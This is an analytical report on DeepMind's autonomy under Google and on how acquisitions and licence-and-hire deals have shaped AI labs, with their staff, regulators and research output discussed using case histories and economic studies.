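Google lost two of its best-known researchers in one week in June 2026. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini who had returned to Google in 2024 through its deal with the start-up Character.AI, went to OpenAI. Two more scientists from the AlphaFold team, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, joined Anthropic. In August, Dean and another of Gemini's leaders, Oriol Vinyals, left to found Discovery Loop.

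The employees who spoke to Nolan gave several reasons for the departures. Competitors with plenty of cash were making aggressive offers, and some researchers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Others were frustrated at being behind. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said such constant pressure burns people out. Google offered some staff large bonuses to stay and said people in the industry often change jobs.

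None of these reasons is about independence, except perhaps the frustration at falling behind, which some staff blamed on the company's priorities. They are colleagues' guesses about other people's motives. The clearest evidence that Google's control drove anyone away comes from Turner and Liguori, who were not among the lab's most famous scientists and who said they left because of military contracts.

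Jumper chose to leave a lab with a record of long-term science and a sister company devoted to drug discovery for a competitor whose main business is selling language models. His move weakens any simple claim that Google's scientists left because commercial AI had crowded out science.

### Two accounts of the lab's autonomy

Engineers and Google's spokespeople gave Nolan opposing descriptions of what the August change means.

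| | Engineers' account | Google's account |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Power is moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California | London remains central, and Hassabis and much of the leadership stay there |
| The lab's separation from Google | Without its own chief executive, the lab is becoming part of the rest of the company | The lab keeps separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu |
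| Hassabis | Some fear that he will eventually leave | He has an expanded role in science and long-term strategy |

Nolan (2026), in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, describes the engineers' worry as the loss of a "firewall" between the lab and its owner. One engineer called the August change a "small step" in a gradual trend. The known facts fit that description fairly well. Since 2023 the lab has merged with a Google team, taken charge of a Google product, and come under a manager who moved to California and already reported directly to Pichai.

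The engineers also have reasons to assume the worst about the change. They work in London, where staff have the most to lose if decisions move to California, and at least some were already unhappy about the delays. The new reporting line is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hassabis reported to Pichai too. Kavukcuoglu also comes from within DeepMind, where he has worked for 13 years, started the deep-learning team and led the work on WaveNet.

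Both accounts could be right about different things, and "research autonomy" and "absorbed" could describe the same arrangement. Kavukcuoglu's researchers might choose their own methods and even some of their own projects, while Google decides how much computing power goes to Gemini and when the next model has to be ready.

The best evidence would be the split of computing power between Gemini and the lab's other research before and after August. If the share for other research fell sharply, the engineers would have the stronger case, even if no manager had cancelled a project. Google's case would be stronger if the lab had successfully refused something that Google's product managers wanted, or had begun long-term projects unrelated to Gemini after August. The hurricane model that *Nature* published that month doesn't resolve the question, because the team did the work under Hassabis. The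 British company's accounts for 2026, which will probably appear in the autumn of 2027, should show whether its workforce is shrinking, but not who directs the lab.

Since August, Google has released Gemini 4 and, in October, published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The company is again among the leaders in AI, which removes some of the pressure that led to the reshuffle. Kavukcuoglu doesn't deserve all the credit, since the lab had begun training the model before he took over. The success could lead Pichai to give him more freedom, or to conclude that closer control worked.

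The union dispute will probably produce firmer evidence sooner, because it forces Google to take positions in public. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at those offices under a new law that gives British unions a right to enter workplaces. DeepMind's organisers expect a ballot in the coming months. If they win, Google will have to decide whether to discuss the use of the lab's research with the people who do it, a discussion the law does not require.

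## Other AI labs that were bought or lost their staff to larger companies

Google bought DNNresearch, a three-person company in Toronto, ten months before it bought DeepMind, and soon absorbed it into Google Brain. Uber, Microsoft and the business-software company ServiceNow each bought an AI lab over the next seven years. Uber closed its lab, but the other two kept running for years after they were bought. Since 2024 large companies have often hired a start-up's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the company. The start-up stays legally independent, but most of its researchers then work for another company.

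### Four purchases

Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor and pioneer of neural networks, set up DNNresearch in 2012 with two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The company had no product. That autumn, the three had won a contest to identify objects in photographs with a neural network whose error rate was 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the next-best team. They published the method, and large companies wanted the people who had invented it.

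Hinton auctioned the company in December 2012 from a hotel room beside Lake Tahoe, as Metz (2021) recounts in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, which was still independent, and Google paid $44 million, according to 21CTO's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*. Google could also offer computers, and it asked Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's", MIT Technology Review reports.

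The University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) announced that the deal would protect the research autonomy of Hinton's graduate students under academic freedom. This promise covered the students who stayed at the university and did not work for Google, but not Krizhevsky and Sutskever, who were moving to the company. Hinton would divide his time between the university and Google, which had recently given his university group $600,000. Space Daily's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) quotes Hinton as "betting on Google's team to be the epicenter of future breakthroughs".

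The acquisition was good for science, at least at first. In 2014 Sutskever and two Google colleagues published a way to train a neural network to turn one sequence of words into another, which became a foundation of machine translation. In 2015 Hinton and others described how to train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique that AI companies still use. Sutskever left at the end of 2015 to help found OpenAI, and Krizhevsky left in 2017. Hinton stayed for ten years, then resigned in 2023 and warned of the dangers of AI (Fortune, 2026). He said he wanted to speak without having to consider the effect on Google, and added that the company had acted responsibly.

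Uber's purchase of Geometric Intelligence went worse. The New York start-up had about 15 staff and worked on AI that could learn from fewer examples. Its founders included the psychologist Gary Marcus, the Cambridge professor Zoubin Ghahramani and Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida. It had published little. According to Hawkins (2016), in *Uber launches its own AI lab to make food deliveries faster*, Uber bought it in December 2016 for an undisclosed sum to staff a new research group, Uber AI Labs, which was meant to improve things like food-delivery routes and autonomous driving.

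Marcus stepped down as the lab's head after four months and became an adviser, according to Fortune's *Head of Uber’s Artificial Intelligence Labs Steps Down After Four Months* (2017). Ghahramani later became Uber's chief scientist. The lab then published far more than Geometric Intelligence had, and much of it had little to do with ride-hailing. It released Pyro, free software for building models that handle uncertainty. Stanley's group worked on neuroevolution, which improves neural networks through mutation and selection. The lab also developed Go-Explore, an algorithm that learned to play very hard video games by remembering promising positions and returning to them before exploring further.

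In May 2020, during the pandemic, Uber closed its AI lab and its incubator for new businesses, Fortune (2020) reported. Uber had lost $2.9 billion in the first quarter and wanted to refocus on "helping people move and delivering things", according to Silicon Republic's *Uber is closing 45 offices and cutting a further 3,000 jobs*. It still planned to invest in autonomous vehicles. Ghahramani went to Google and Stanley to OpenAI. *Nature* published the lab's Go-Explore paper in February 2021, nine months after the closure.

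Microsoft bought Maluuba in January 2017, also for an undisclosed sum. Maluuba was a Canadian company that had sold voice-assistant software and then opened a research lab in Montréal to work on machines that read and hold conversations. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, advised the company. Shortly before the sale, its researchers released NewsQA, a set of more than 100,000 questions about news articles that anyone could use to test a reading program.

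When Microsoft bought Maluuba, it promised to double the Montréal team within two years, and the lab became part of Microsoft Research. Five months after the purchase, the lab published a program that reached the maximum score of 999,990 in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The program divided the game among more than 150 small agents, each responsible for one pellet or ghost, and another agent combined their outputs. The lab also released TextWorld, which generates text-based games for training AI. Maluuba's founders eventually left and started another AI company, but the Montréal lab was still publishing in 2025, when its researchers released a tool for teaching AI models to debug software.

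Element AI, also in Montréal, was the largest of the four companies. Bengio co-founded it in 2016 with the entrepreneur Jean-François Gagné and others. It raised more than $250 million to build AI software for large businesses, and also ran a research group. The group's best-known paper, N-BEATS, showed in 2019 that a fairly simple neural network could beat established statistical methods at forecasting. ServiceNow agreed to buy the company in November 2020 for about $230 million, less than it had raised.

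ServiceNow bought Element AI for its scientists and engineers. It wound down most of the lab's work for customers and let many other employees go, but promised to create an AI centre in Canada. Co-founder Yoshua Bengio became an adviser, and another co-founder, Nicolas Chapados, went on to run research at ServiceNow. In 2023 ServiceNow and the AI platform Hugging Face led a project that released StarCoder, a model for writing computer code, along with its training data. The research group's work has since moved closer to ServiceNow's products. WorkArena, published in 2024, tests whether AI agents can do office tasks on ServiceNow's software.

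| Company bought | Buyer and year | Price | What the buyer promised | What happened to its leaders | Whether a lab survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNNresearch | Google, 2013 | $44 million | Academic freedom for students at the university | Hinton stayed ten years, Sutskever under three | No, the founders joined Google Brain |
| Geometric Intelligence | Uber, 2016 | Undisclosed | A new AI lab | Marcus ran the lab for four months, and Ghahramani stayed until 2020 | No, Uber closed it in 2020 |
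| Maluuba | Microsoft, 2017 | Undisclosed | Twice as many staff in Montréal | The founders left later | Yes, as Microsoft Research Montréal |
| Element AI | ServiceNow, 2020 | About $230 million | An AI centre in Canada | Chapados ran research at ServiceNow, and Bengio advised | Yes, as ServiceNow's research group |

None of the promises in the table gave the scientists who joined the buyer a right to choose their research questions or to publish. Microsoft, Uber and ServiceNow offered staff and buildings, and their scientists published because the companies allowed it. DeepMind's founders had tried to get stronger commitments in writing.

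### How a company can take a lab's staff without buying it

An acquirer normally pays shareholders for their shares and takes on everything the company has, including its debts and lawsuits. American law also requires companies to report large purchases of voting shares or assets before completing them, then wait while regulators decide whether to investigate. A deal to license a lab's technology and hire its staff avoids most of this.

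Suppose Lantern, the invented search company, wants the team at a start-up with 80 staff, whose investors have put in $300 million. The deal could go like this:

1. Lantern offers jobs to the founders and 60 of their colleagues. Each of them resigns and signs an individual contract.
2. Lantern pays the start-up $500 million for a licence to its technology, so that the people it has hired can go on using what they built. The licence is non-exclusive, meaning that the start-up can still use the technology and license it to others.
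3. The start-up and its investors agree not to sue Lantern for taking the staff.
4. The start-up pays $450 million of the fee to its investors, who make one and a half times their money, and keeps $50 million.
5. The start-up appoints a new head and carries on with about 20 people, its name and its code.

The investors have been paid much as if they had sold the company, but no shares have changed hands. Lantern has the team without taking on the start-up's debts. Investors have little bargaining power once the founders want to leave, because a company whose value depends on its scientists could be worth very little without them. Their best option is usually to accept payment for allowing the team to leave.

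### Inflection, Character.AI and Scale AI

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who moved to Google in 2019, started Inflection in 2022 with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind scientist. Inflection trained its own language models and offered Pi, a chatbot designed to be friendly and emotionally intelligent. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models.

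*Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives the fullest description of the deal. The licence was one of several agreements. Inflection and its shareholders received a separate payment for waiving any claims over the hiring. Microsoft also increased its existing line of credit to Inflection and agreed that some of the people it had hired would help Inflection with engineering for a time. Inflection therefore needed help from its former staff, now at Microsoft, to keep its own technology running.

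Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright made no sense because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want another one, Pi's users or a new trademark. The CMA thought Microsoft's internal documents supported this "to an extent" but also showed other motives, which the published decision leaves out.

Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI and Simonyan its chief scientist. Jordan Hoffmann, who had led DeepMind's Chinchilla study before joining Inflection, ran Microsoft's AI hub in London, according to *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI’s Partnership a Merger* (Jackson, 2024). Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 it announced a limit on free use of Pi to save computing power. In November 2025 Suleyman set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft.

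Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 after it declined to release the chatbot they had built there. They founded Character.AI, which let people talk to invented characters and had about 20 million monthly users by 2024. That August, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology. Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 staff moved to Google, and the start-up's investors sold their shares at a valuation of about $2.5 billion.

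Character.AI kept most of its employees and all of its users, but it stopped trying to build the largest models itself and relied more on models that others had released. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the chatbots. In May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the claims against Google, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI after 22 months.

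In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI in non-voting shares, which implies a value of about $29 billion for the whole company. Scale mainly supplied AI companies with training data that people had written or labelled, though it also had a research group that published tests of AI models. Most of the money went to Scale's existing shareholders, and its founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with a few colleagues. He was still running Meta's AI division when it released its first model in April 2026.

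Scale kept more staff than Inflection did, but it lost customers. OpenAI and Google cut back their work with it because a lab's data orders can reveal what it is training its models to do, and neither wanted a company with that knowledge to be close to Meta. Scale became less valuable to Meta's competitors even though Meta had no votes and Scale promised to keep customers' information confidential. In July 2025 Scale dismissed 14 percent of its employees. Its researchers kept publishing, including a harder test of AI programmers that September.

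| Company | Hiring company and year | Reported payment | Who moved | What the remaining company did | How long the main leader stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, 2024 | About $650 million | Almost all staff | Sold AI to businesses | At least 20 months (Suleyman) |
| Character.AI | Google, 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Founders and about 30 others | Kept its app, stopped building the largest models | 22 months (Shazeer) |
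| Scale AI | Meta, 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49 percent | Founder and a few colleagues | Kept selling data, with fewer large customers | At least 10 months (Wang) |

### Nvidia's version, in which the founders stay

In August 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software that Poolside, a start-up that makes AI models for programmers, uses to build them. It also offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, takes the terms from a letter to Poolside's investors, which says the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (buying a company to get its staff). Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027.

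Poolside's three founders are staying, unlike at Inflection and Character.AI, and Nvidia is investing another $1 billion in the remaining company at a valuation of $12 billion before the investment, which gives it a stake of about 8 percent. If Nvidia had valued Poolside's software at nothing, it would be paying about $55 million for each person it hoped to hire, so it must either value the software highly or think those people are exceptional.

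In December 2025 Nvidia had made a similar deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. It paid $20 billion for a licence and hired the founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives. By August 2026 investors, including Nvidia, valued what remained of Groq at $3.5 billion, Dina reports, less than a fifth of what Nvidia had paid, though Groq still had its technology. Most of the value may have lain in the people, or investors may have doubted that Groq could compete without them.

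### What the competition authorities made of it

The CMA was the first major authority to publish a full decision on one of these deals. It opened its formal inquiry into Inflection on 16 July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September (CMA, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). Inflection's team had already been working at Microsoft for months when the inquiry opened.

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control, and it defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business. Microsoft argued that it had acquired no enterprise, only "bare assets", the kind of staff and rights that any company can find on the open market. It said that Inflection's staff had individually resigned and accepted jobs, that no minimum number had to join, and that some had stayed or gone elsewhere. It also said that Inflection still owned its products and technology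 and could license them to anyone.

The CMA disagreed. It asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it would have by hiring the same number of skilled people separately, and whether the difference came from the team having worked together at Inflection. It concluded that Microsoft had gained a team with established projects, priorities and ways of working, which could move straight on to Microsoft's products. It also noted that AI technology goes out of date quickly unless experts keep developing it. The team was therefore the core of the business, and taking it over could count as a merger even without the licence.

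The CMA decided that it could review the deal, but found no harm to competition. Pi had a very small share of chatbot visits in Britain and had been unable to sustain its user growth. Competitors were not worried about Pi's emotional intelligence and could have copied its features if customers had come to want them. None of the business customers that had considered Inflection's models found them more attractive than those of better-established suppliers.

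This test protects customers but gives little protection to research. A lab with important ideas but no products has no customers, so its absorption by a larger company might not count as harm unless the regulator could show that the lab would have become a serious competitor. The CMA considered whether Inflection was an important source of innovation and decided that it was not, but it meant innovation that would put pressure on Microsoft's products. A lab whose main contribution was open publication could easily fall short of that standard.

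The CMA's power to review Inflection depended partly on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft and Inflection had to supply at least a quarter of some market between them, and the CMA got past that figure by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because Microsoft could influence OpenAI. The regulator later decided that the OpenAI partnership itself did not qualify for a merger investigation, because it thought Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to gain control (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). It had earlier reached the same result on Microsoft's small investment in the French company Mistral, which, like the OpenAI partnership, did not move a whole team (*Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry*, 2024).

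Seven European Union countries asked the European Commission to examine the Inflection deal, but withdrew their requests in September 2024 after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. Germany's competition office decided that the deal was a merger but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for the office to act.

Since shortly after the Groq deal, the US Justice Department has been investigating whether Nvidia designed it to avoid a merger review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains that the case would be hard to win because American merger law mostly concerns changes in who controls a company, and Groq gave up no control when it granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence. The department would have to argue that the deal was a merger in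 effect, though not on paper. It could seek fines, but it is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal, and it would be difficult to return hundreds of engineers to a company they had left.

Some American lawmakers have criticised the Poolside deal for the same reason, according to 杨's *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*, a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. Regulators are also paying more attention to ordinary purchases that are too small to require reporting. In *Can Your Deal Withstand Heightened FTC and DOJ “Killer Acquisition” Scrutiny?*, a law firm's advice to clients, Hoppe (2026) warns that officials increasingly suspect large companies of buying AI start-ups to remove a future competitor. The firm sells advice on such purchases, so it has some reason to stress the danger.

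### AMD buys World Labs

AMD's deal for World Labs was the main purchase of an AI research lab in 2026, not counting SpaceX's takeover of xAI, since Elon Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, agreed in September to pay $8.2 billion, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, created ImageNet, the photo collection used in the contest that made Hinton's company famous. She and her co-founders started World Labs in 2024 to build models that understand and generate three-dimensional space.

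AMD's purchase of World Labs took seven weeks from announcement to completion, even though it needed regulatory approval. It helped that the two companies are not competitors, and a company buying its rival could not finish as quickly. But the deal shows that a large company can buy a lab outright without a long wait. By comparison, Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia would gain control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

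Li became AMD's chief scientist, reporting directly to its chief executive, Lisa Su, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). World Labs (2026) says that two other founders, Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall, will help her lead the team within AMD, and that AMD is committed to "widely accessible open models". AMD plans to have the researchers work with its engineers on hardware and software, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026).

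AMD has a good commercial reason to keep the promise about open models because it sells chips, which people need to run the models they download for free. Nothing World Labs has announced would prevent AMD from charging for the models, which would weaken the promise. The purchase closed on 16 November, so it is too early to tell what the lab will publish under its new owner.

### Which features went with survival

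Among the four older purchases, the clearest difference between the labs that survived and those that closed seems to be the buyer's finances. Microsoft and ServiceNow were profitable when their labs survived, while Uber was losing billions when it closed its lab. But rich companies also close labs, as Microsoft did in Silicon Valley in 2014. A profitable owner therefore gives a lab some protection from a sudden crisis, but very little if the owner changes its mind.

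Prestige did not protect Uber's lab, even though Ghahramani and Stanley were leading scientists in their fields and *Nature* published the lab's work. It did help the lab's staff, who quickly found jobs at Google and OpenAI. Prestige may even make a lab less stable, since its scientists can leave whenever they are unhappy, and the licensing deals exist because large companies will pay so much to hire such people.

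Distance from the buyer's products fits the pattern fairly well. Maluuba worked on language, which Microsoft needed for its software, and ServiceNow's researchers test AI on ServiceNow's own platform. Uber's lab worked on video games and neuroevolution, which had little to do with taxis. DeepMind is an exception, because it spent years on board games and proteins while its owner, Google, sold search advertising. Google could afford this research and Uber could not, so distance may matter mainly when money is short.

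The effect of a lab's size is the hardest to judge. DNNresearch had only three people, too few to form a separate lab inside Google, while Element AI had hundreds and kept a research group. But Element AI's business did not survive, and Uber closed its lab even though it had grown well beyond its original 15 people.

The licensing deals offer little comparison on this point because the hired teams were meant to join the buyer's own projects. Inflection's team went to work on Copilot and Shazeer on Gemini. Each company left behind survived, at least at first, but Inflection and Character.AI gave up their most ambitious research. Poolside may do better because its founders stayed.

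Four purchases are too few to prove much. Both surviving labs were in Montréal, and that fits the outcomes as well as the buyers' finances do. The location might matter, since the city's universities produce many AI researchers, but it could easily be a coincidence. Suppose a feature has no effect on survival, and a coin toss decides whether each of four labs has it. The feature will still match the outcomes perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. Checking four such features gives a 41 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match, and checking ten gives a 74 percent chance.

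This list of well-known purchases probably makes it look as if labs survive acquisition more often than they do, because a company that buys five unknown researchers and quietly moves them to other work leaves few traces. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened without a sale. Element AI, for example, sold for less than its investors had put in, and its research group might have closed sooner if ServiceNow had not bought it.

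## What studies of many acquisitions and corporate labs found

Economists have studied thousands of acquisitions in other industries to separate the effect of a sale from luck. They have also tracked how much science large companies publish and where AI researchers go to work. Few of the companies in the merger studies resembled an AI lab, so some findings apply better than others to labs like DeepMind.

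### Labs that sold and labs that nearly sold

Labs that sell themselves are rarely typical. Some sell because they are running out of money, and others sell just after a discovery they will struggle to repeat. Either kind of lab might have published less even if it had stayed independent.

Suppose that 20 labs each publish 50 papers in the year before they are acquired, but only 30 a year three years later. Another 20 similar labs agree to sell, but a stock market crash stops the deals, and their output falls from 50 papers a year each to 35 over the same period. The acquired labs would probably have fallen to about 35 anyway, so the acquisition accounts for only about 5 of the 20 papers a year that each lab lost.

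The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. If an economist used 20 labs that had never sought a buyer, and whose output had grown from 50 to 55 papers a year, the sale would appear to have reduced output by 25 papers a year. Labs whose deals collapsed make a better comparison because they had also wanted to sell, but only if the deals collapsed for reasons unrelated to research. If buyers had walked away after discovering that a lab's research was poor, the comparison group would contain the weakest labs, and selling would look less harmful than it was.

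### Novelty after a merger

Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, compared companies acquired in friendly mergers, to which both sides agreed, with companies whose friendly mergers had fallen through. He read news reports on each failed deal and kept only those that had failed for reasons unrelated to research, such as the 1987 stock market crash. He measured the novelty of a company's research by how often later patents cited its patents.

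Novelty fell by about 60 percent, relative to the comparison group, when the buyer was in a different line of business, but there was no such fall in mergers within the same line of business. This difference helps to rule out the possibility that investor pressure made companies work harder after a failed merger, since that pressure would have affected both types of merger.

Seru's explanation is that researchers know much more than head office about whether a new idea will work, so they have a reason to exaggerate its chances when they compete with other divisions for money. Executives who expect this may prefer projects they can judge for themselves, which tend to be less original. This fits the evidence that novelty fell most at buyers that already moved money actively between their divisions. Most of the fall came from inventors who stayed and did less influential work.

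The buyers may have recognised the problem. After the merger, they formed more alliances and joint ventures with other companies, and their market value and accounting results did not suffer. Microsoft similarly paid for uncertain research outside the company by funding OpenAI.

DeepMind built AlphaFold after Google bought it, although Seru's average would suggest that its research became less original, because its work was very different from Google's main business. One success is consistent with that average, but Google's management of the lab may also have helped. According to the abstract of *Firm Boundaries Matter*, conglomerates that do more novel research tend to decentralise their research budgets, and Google let DeepMind run its own research programme for nine years. If decentralisation protects originality, the 2023 merger with Google Brain was a greater risk to DeepMind's research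 than the 2014 sale.

Seru's method is harder to apply to AI labs. They release much of their best work as papers, software and models, which patent citations capture poorly. They also need far more computing power than most research companies did in the 1980s, so a lab whose sale collapsed might have to give up its largest experiments. Labs that sold could then do better than the comparison group even if the buyer managed them poorly.

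Koh, Wang and You (2020) also compared completed mergers with withdrawn ones, and confirmed that the acquired companies became less innovative, but found that research productivity rose significantly after the merger. Both can happen together. For example, a lab that produced 100 patents a year for $100 million could produce 80 for $60 million after a merger, which lowers the cost of each from $1 million to $750,000. The buyer gains, but anyone outside the company who would have built on the other 20 inventions loses.

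Acquisitions also seem to change what inventors work on. Bena, Erel and colleagues (2023), in *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, compared the wording of patents that the same lead inventors filed before and after their company was bought. The later patents were 29 to 47 percent more specific to the work of the buyer's own inventors, relative to a benchmark group. The researchers think this may be one reason to buy a company, because it is hard to write a contract that persuades an independent supplier to specialise in one customer's needs. Specialising in this way gives the inventors less freedom to choose their research questions. The finding probably applies to AI labs, since Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft's Copilot and DeepMind's main project is now Gemini.

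### Drug projects that buyers stopped

A buyer may also want a project to end. Suppose a company makes $100 million from a blood-pressure drug, and a start-up needs to spend another $30 million to finish a competing one. The finished drug would earn the start-up $60 million and reduce the company's profit to $50 million. The start-up would go ahead because it would gain $30 million after paying to finish the drug.

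If the older company owned both drugs, it would make $120 million in total, because most patients would switch from one to the other. It would gain only $20 million by spending $30 million, so it would stop the project. But it would still pay up to $50 million for the start-up, to avoid losing that much to a competitor, and the start-up should accept any offer above $30 million. This extends Arrow's argument about monopolists to the purchase of a rival's invention.

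*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examined 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. The researchers counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same condition in the same way. Buyers were 23.4 percent less likely to continue developing overlapping projects than other projects they had bought. The researchers estimated that an overlapping project had about a 13 percent chance of showing some activity in a given year, instead of 17.5 percent. Before the purchases, the two groups had progressed at similar rates.

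Development of overlapping projects fell most where the buyer had most to lose, in markets with few competing drugs and where the buyer's own patent still had years to run. Purchases of these projects also clustered just below the value at which American companies must notify the competition authorities. The result held for companies that had only one project, which suggests that buyers were not simply dropping the weakest of several. The researchers estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the purchases, or about 46 to 63 a year, were made to kill a competing drug.

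More than nine in ten purchases had some other purpose. The researchers also caution that the overall effect on society is unclear, because the prospect of selling to a large company may encourage people to start drug companies.

The method suits drugs unusually well because a drug has to pass through set stages of testing, so outsiders can usually tell when work on it has stopped. They rarely know when an AI lab drops a project. Shelving an AI project also gives the buyer less protection, because a patent lets a drug's owner keep others from making it, while AI researchers can leave and use what they know at another company. Buyers of AI labs may still have a weaker incentive to shelve projects, but it probably did not drive Microsoft's deal with Inflection, whose chatbot had too few users to be a threat.

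### How quickly acquired staff leave

Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census records to study how many employees left after larger companies bought 3,700 high-tech start-ups between 1990 and 2011. He compared 230,000 of the start-ups' employees with 1.6 million regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year, matching them by earnings, age and gender. In the first year after the purchase, 34 percent of the acquired employees left, compared with 12 percent of the regular hires. The gap narrowed over the next two years.

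Kim argues that the acquired employees left more often because they had not chosen their new employer. He left out founders, who usually take part in the decision to sell. He measured the mismatch between a start-up and its buyer by whether people who had left each company earlier tended to join young companies or established ones. Acquired employees were more likely to leave when people who had left their start-up had joined young companies more often than people who had left the buyer. This mismatch made no difference for ordinary hires, who had known what they were joining. High earners were especially likely to leave. Companies that bought several start-ups got better at keeping people.

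The records don't show who resigned and who lost their job. Kim reduced this problem by excluding anyone who stayed less than two quarters, and he found that the two groups were about equally likely to become unemployed after leaving.

This result can be reconciled with Seru's finding that inventors left at similar rates whether or not the merger went ahead, because the two studies used different comparison groups. Seru compared inventors whose company was bought with inventors whose company nearly was, and many in both groups left. Kim compared acquired employees with people who had just chosen to join the buyer. Together, the studies suggest that a company keeps a smaller share of the people it acquires than of the people it hires, but that some of the acquired staff would have left even without a sale. Among the drug companies that Cunningham and colleagues studied, only 22 percent of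 the inventors ever worked for the buyer.

Of these findings, Kim's probably applies best to AI labs because his sample consists of high-tech start-ups, though none of the purchases is recent. It may explain less about the licensing-and-hiring deals of 2024 and later. Everyone who moved from Inflection to Microsoft accepted a job offer, so they had a choice that ordinary acquired employees don't, although staying at a company without its leaders was unattractive.

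Kim's later version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found a smaller gap in departures where the founders stayed, where employees had worked at the start-up for longer, and where the buyer kept the start-up structurally separate. For years after the sale, DeepMind's founders stayed and Google kept the lab structurally separate. This may help explain why so many of its scientists stayed, but retention payments and access to Google's computers are also plausible reasons.

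### Buyers that raised a company's output

Some mergers have been followed by more invention. The economist Creanza studied the wave of mergers that created many of America's largest industrial companies around 1900. The merged companies roughly quadrupled their patenting compared with companies in the same broad field of technology that did not merge. Their breakthroughs, meaning patents that were both highly novel and highly influential, rose sixfold. The companies that merged may have had better prospects to begin with, so this comparison is weaker than one with companies whose planned mergers fell through, though Creanza also uses other methods.

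Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Guadalupe, Kuzmina and Thomas, who found that companies became more innovative after a multinational bought them. A multinational can offer a smaller company money, technology and access to foreign customers, all of which make an invention worth more.

AI labs may benefit from a purchase for similar reasons. A lab that cannot afford enough chips can run larger experiments once it belongs to a company that owns data centres. The gain should be greatest for labs that build large models and much smaller for those whose work needs little computing. Mergers may therefore raise output more in AI than in the industries Seru studied, although nobody has yet measured the effect with a good comparison group. Relying on the buyer's data centres also makes the lab more dependent on the buyer, so its output may rise while its independence falls.

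### Large companies' retreat from science

Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, found that company scientists published less over time between 1980 and 2006. Likely causes include tougher competition, companies narrowing their range of businesses, and rivals benefiting too much from the research. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of this research, includes a graph of how often companies' inventions draw on corporate science. By 2015 the measure of use by rivals had risen about tenfold, while companies' use of their own science had risen about fivefold. Companies have less reason to publish when rivals benefit this much, which is the reasoning behind DeepMind's tighter rules for papers. The summary also mentions changes in what the US government buys from companies as a possible cause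 of the decline in publishing.

Universities took over much of the research but could not fully replace the corporate labs. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) argues that university findings are often not in a form that companies can readily turn into products. Corporate labs had brought together people from many disciplines on a scale that small companies and university licensing offices could not match. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) found that patents had become less likely to draw on novel science, and that this was correlated with large companies' withdrawal from research, especially in the physical sciences. Something else could have caused both changes.

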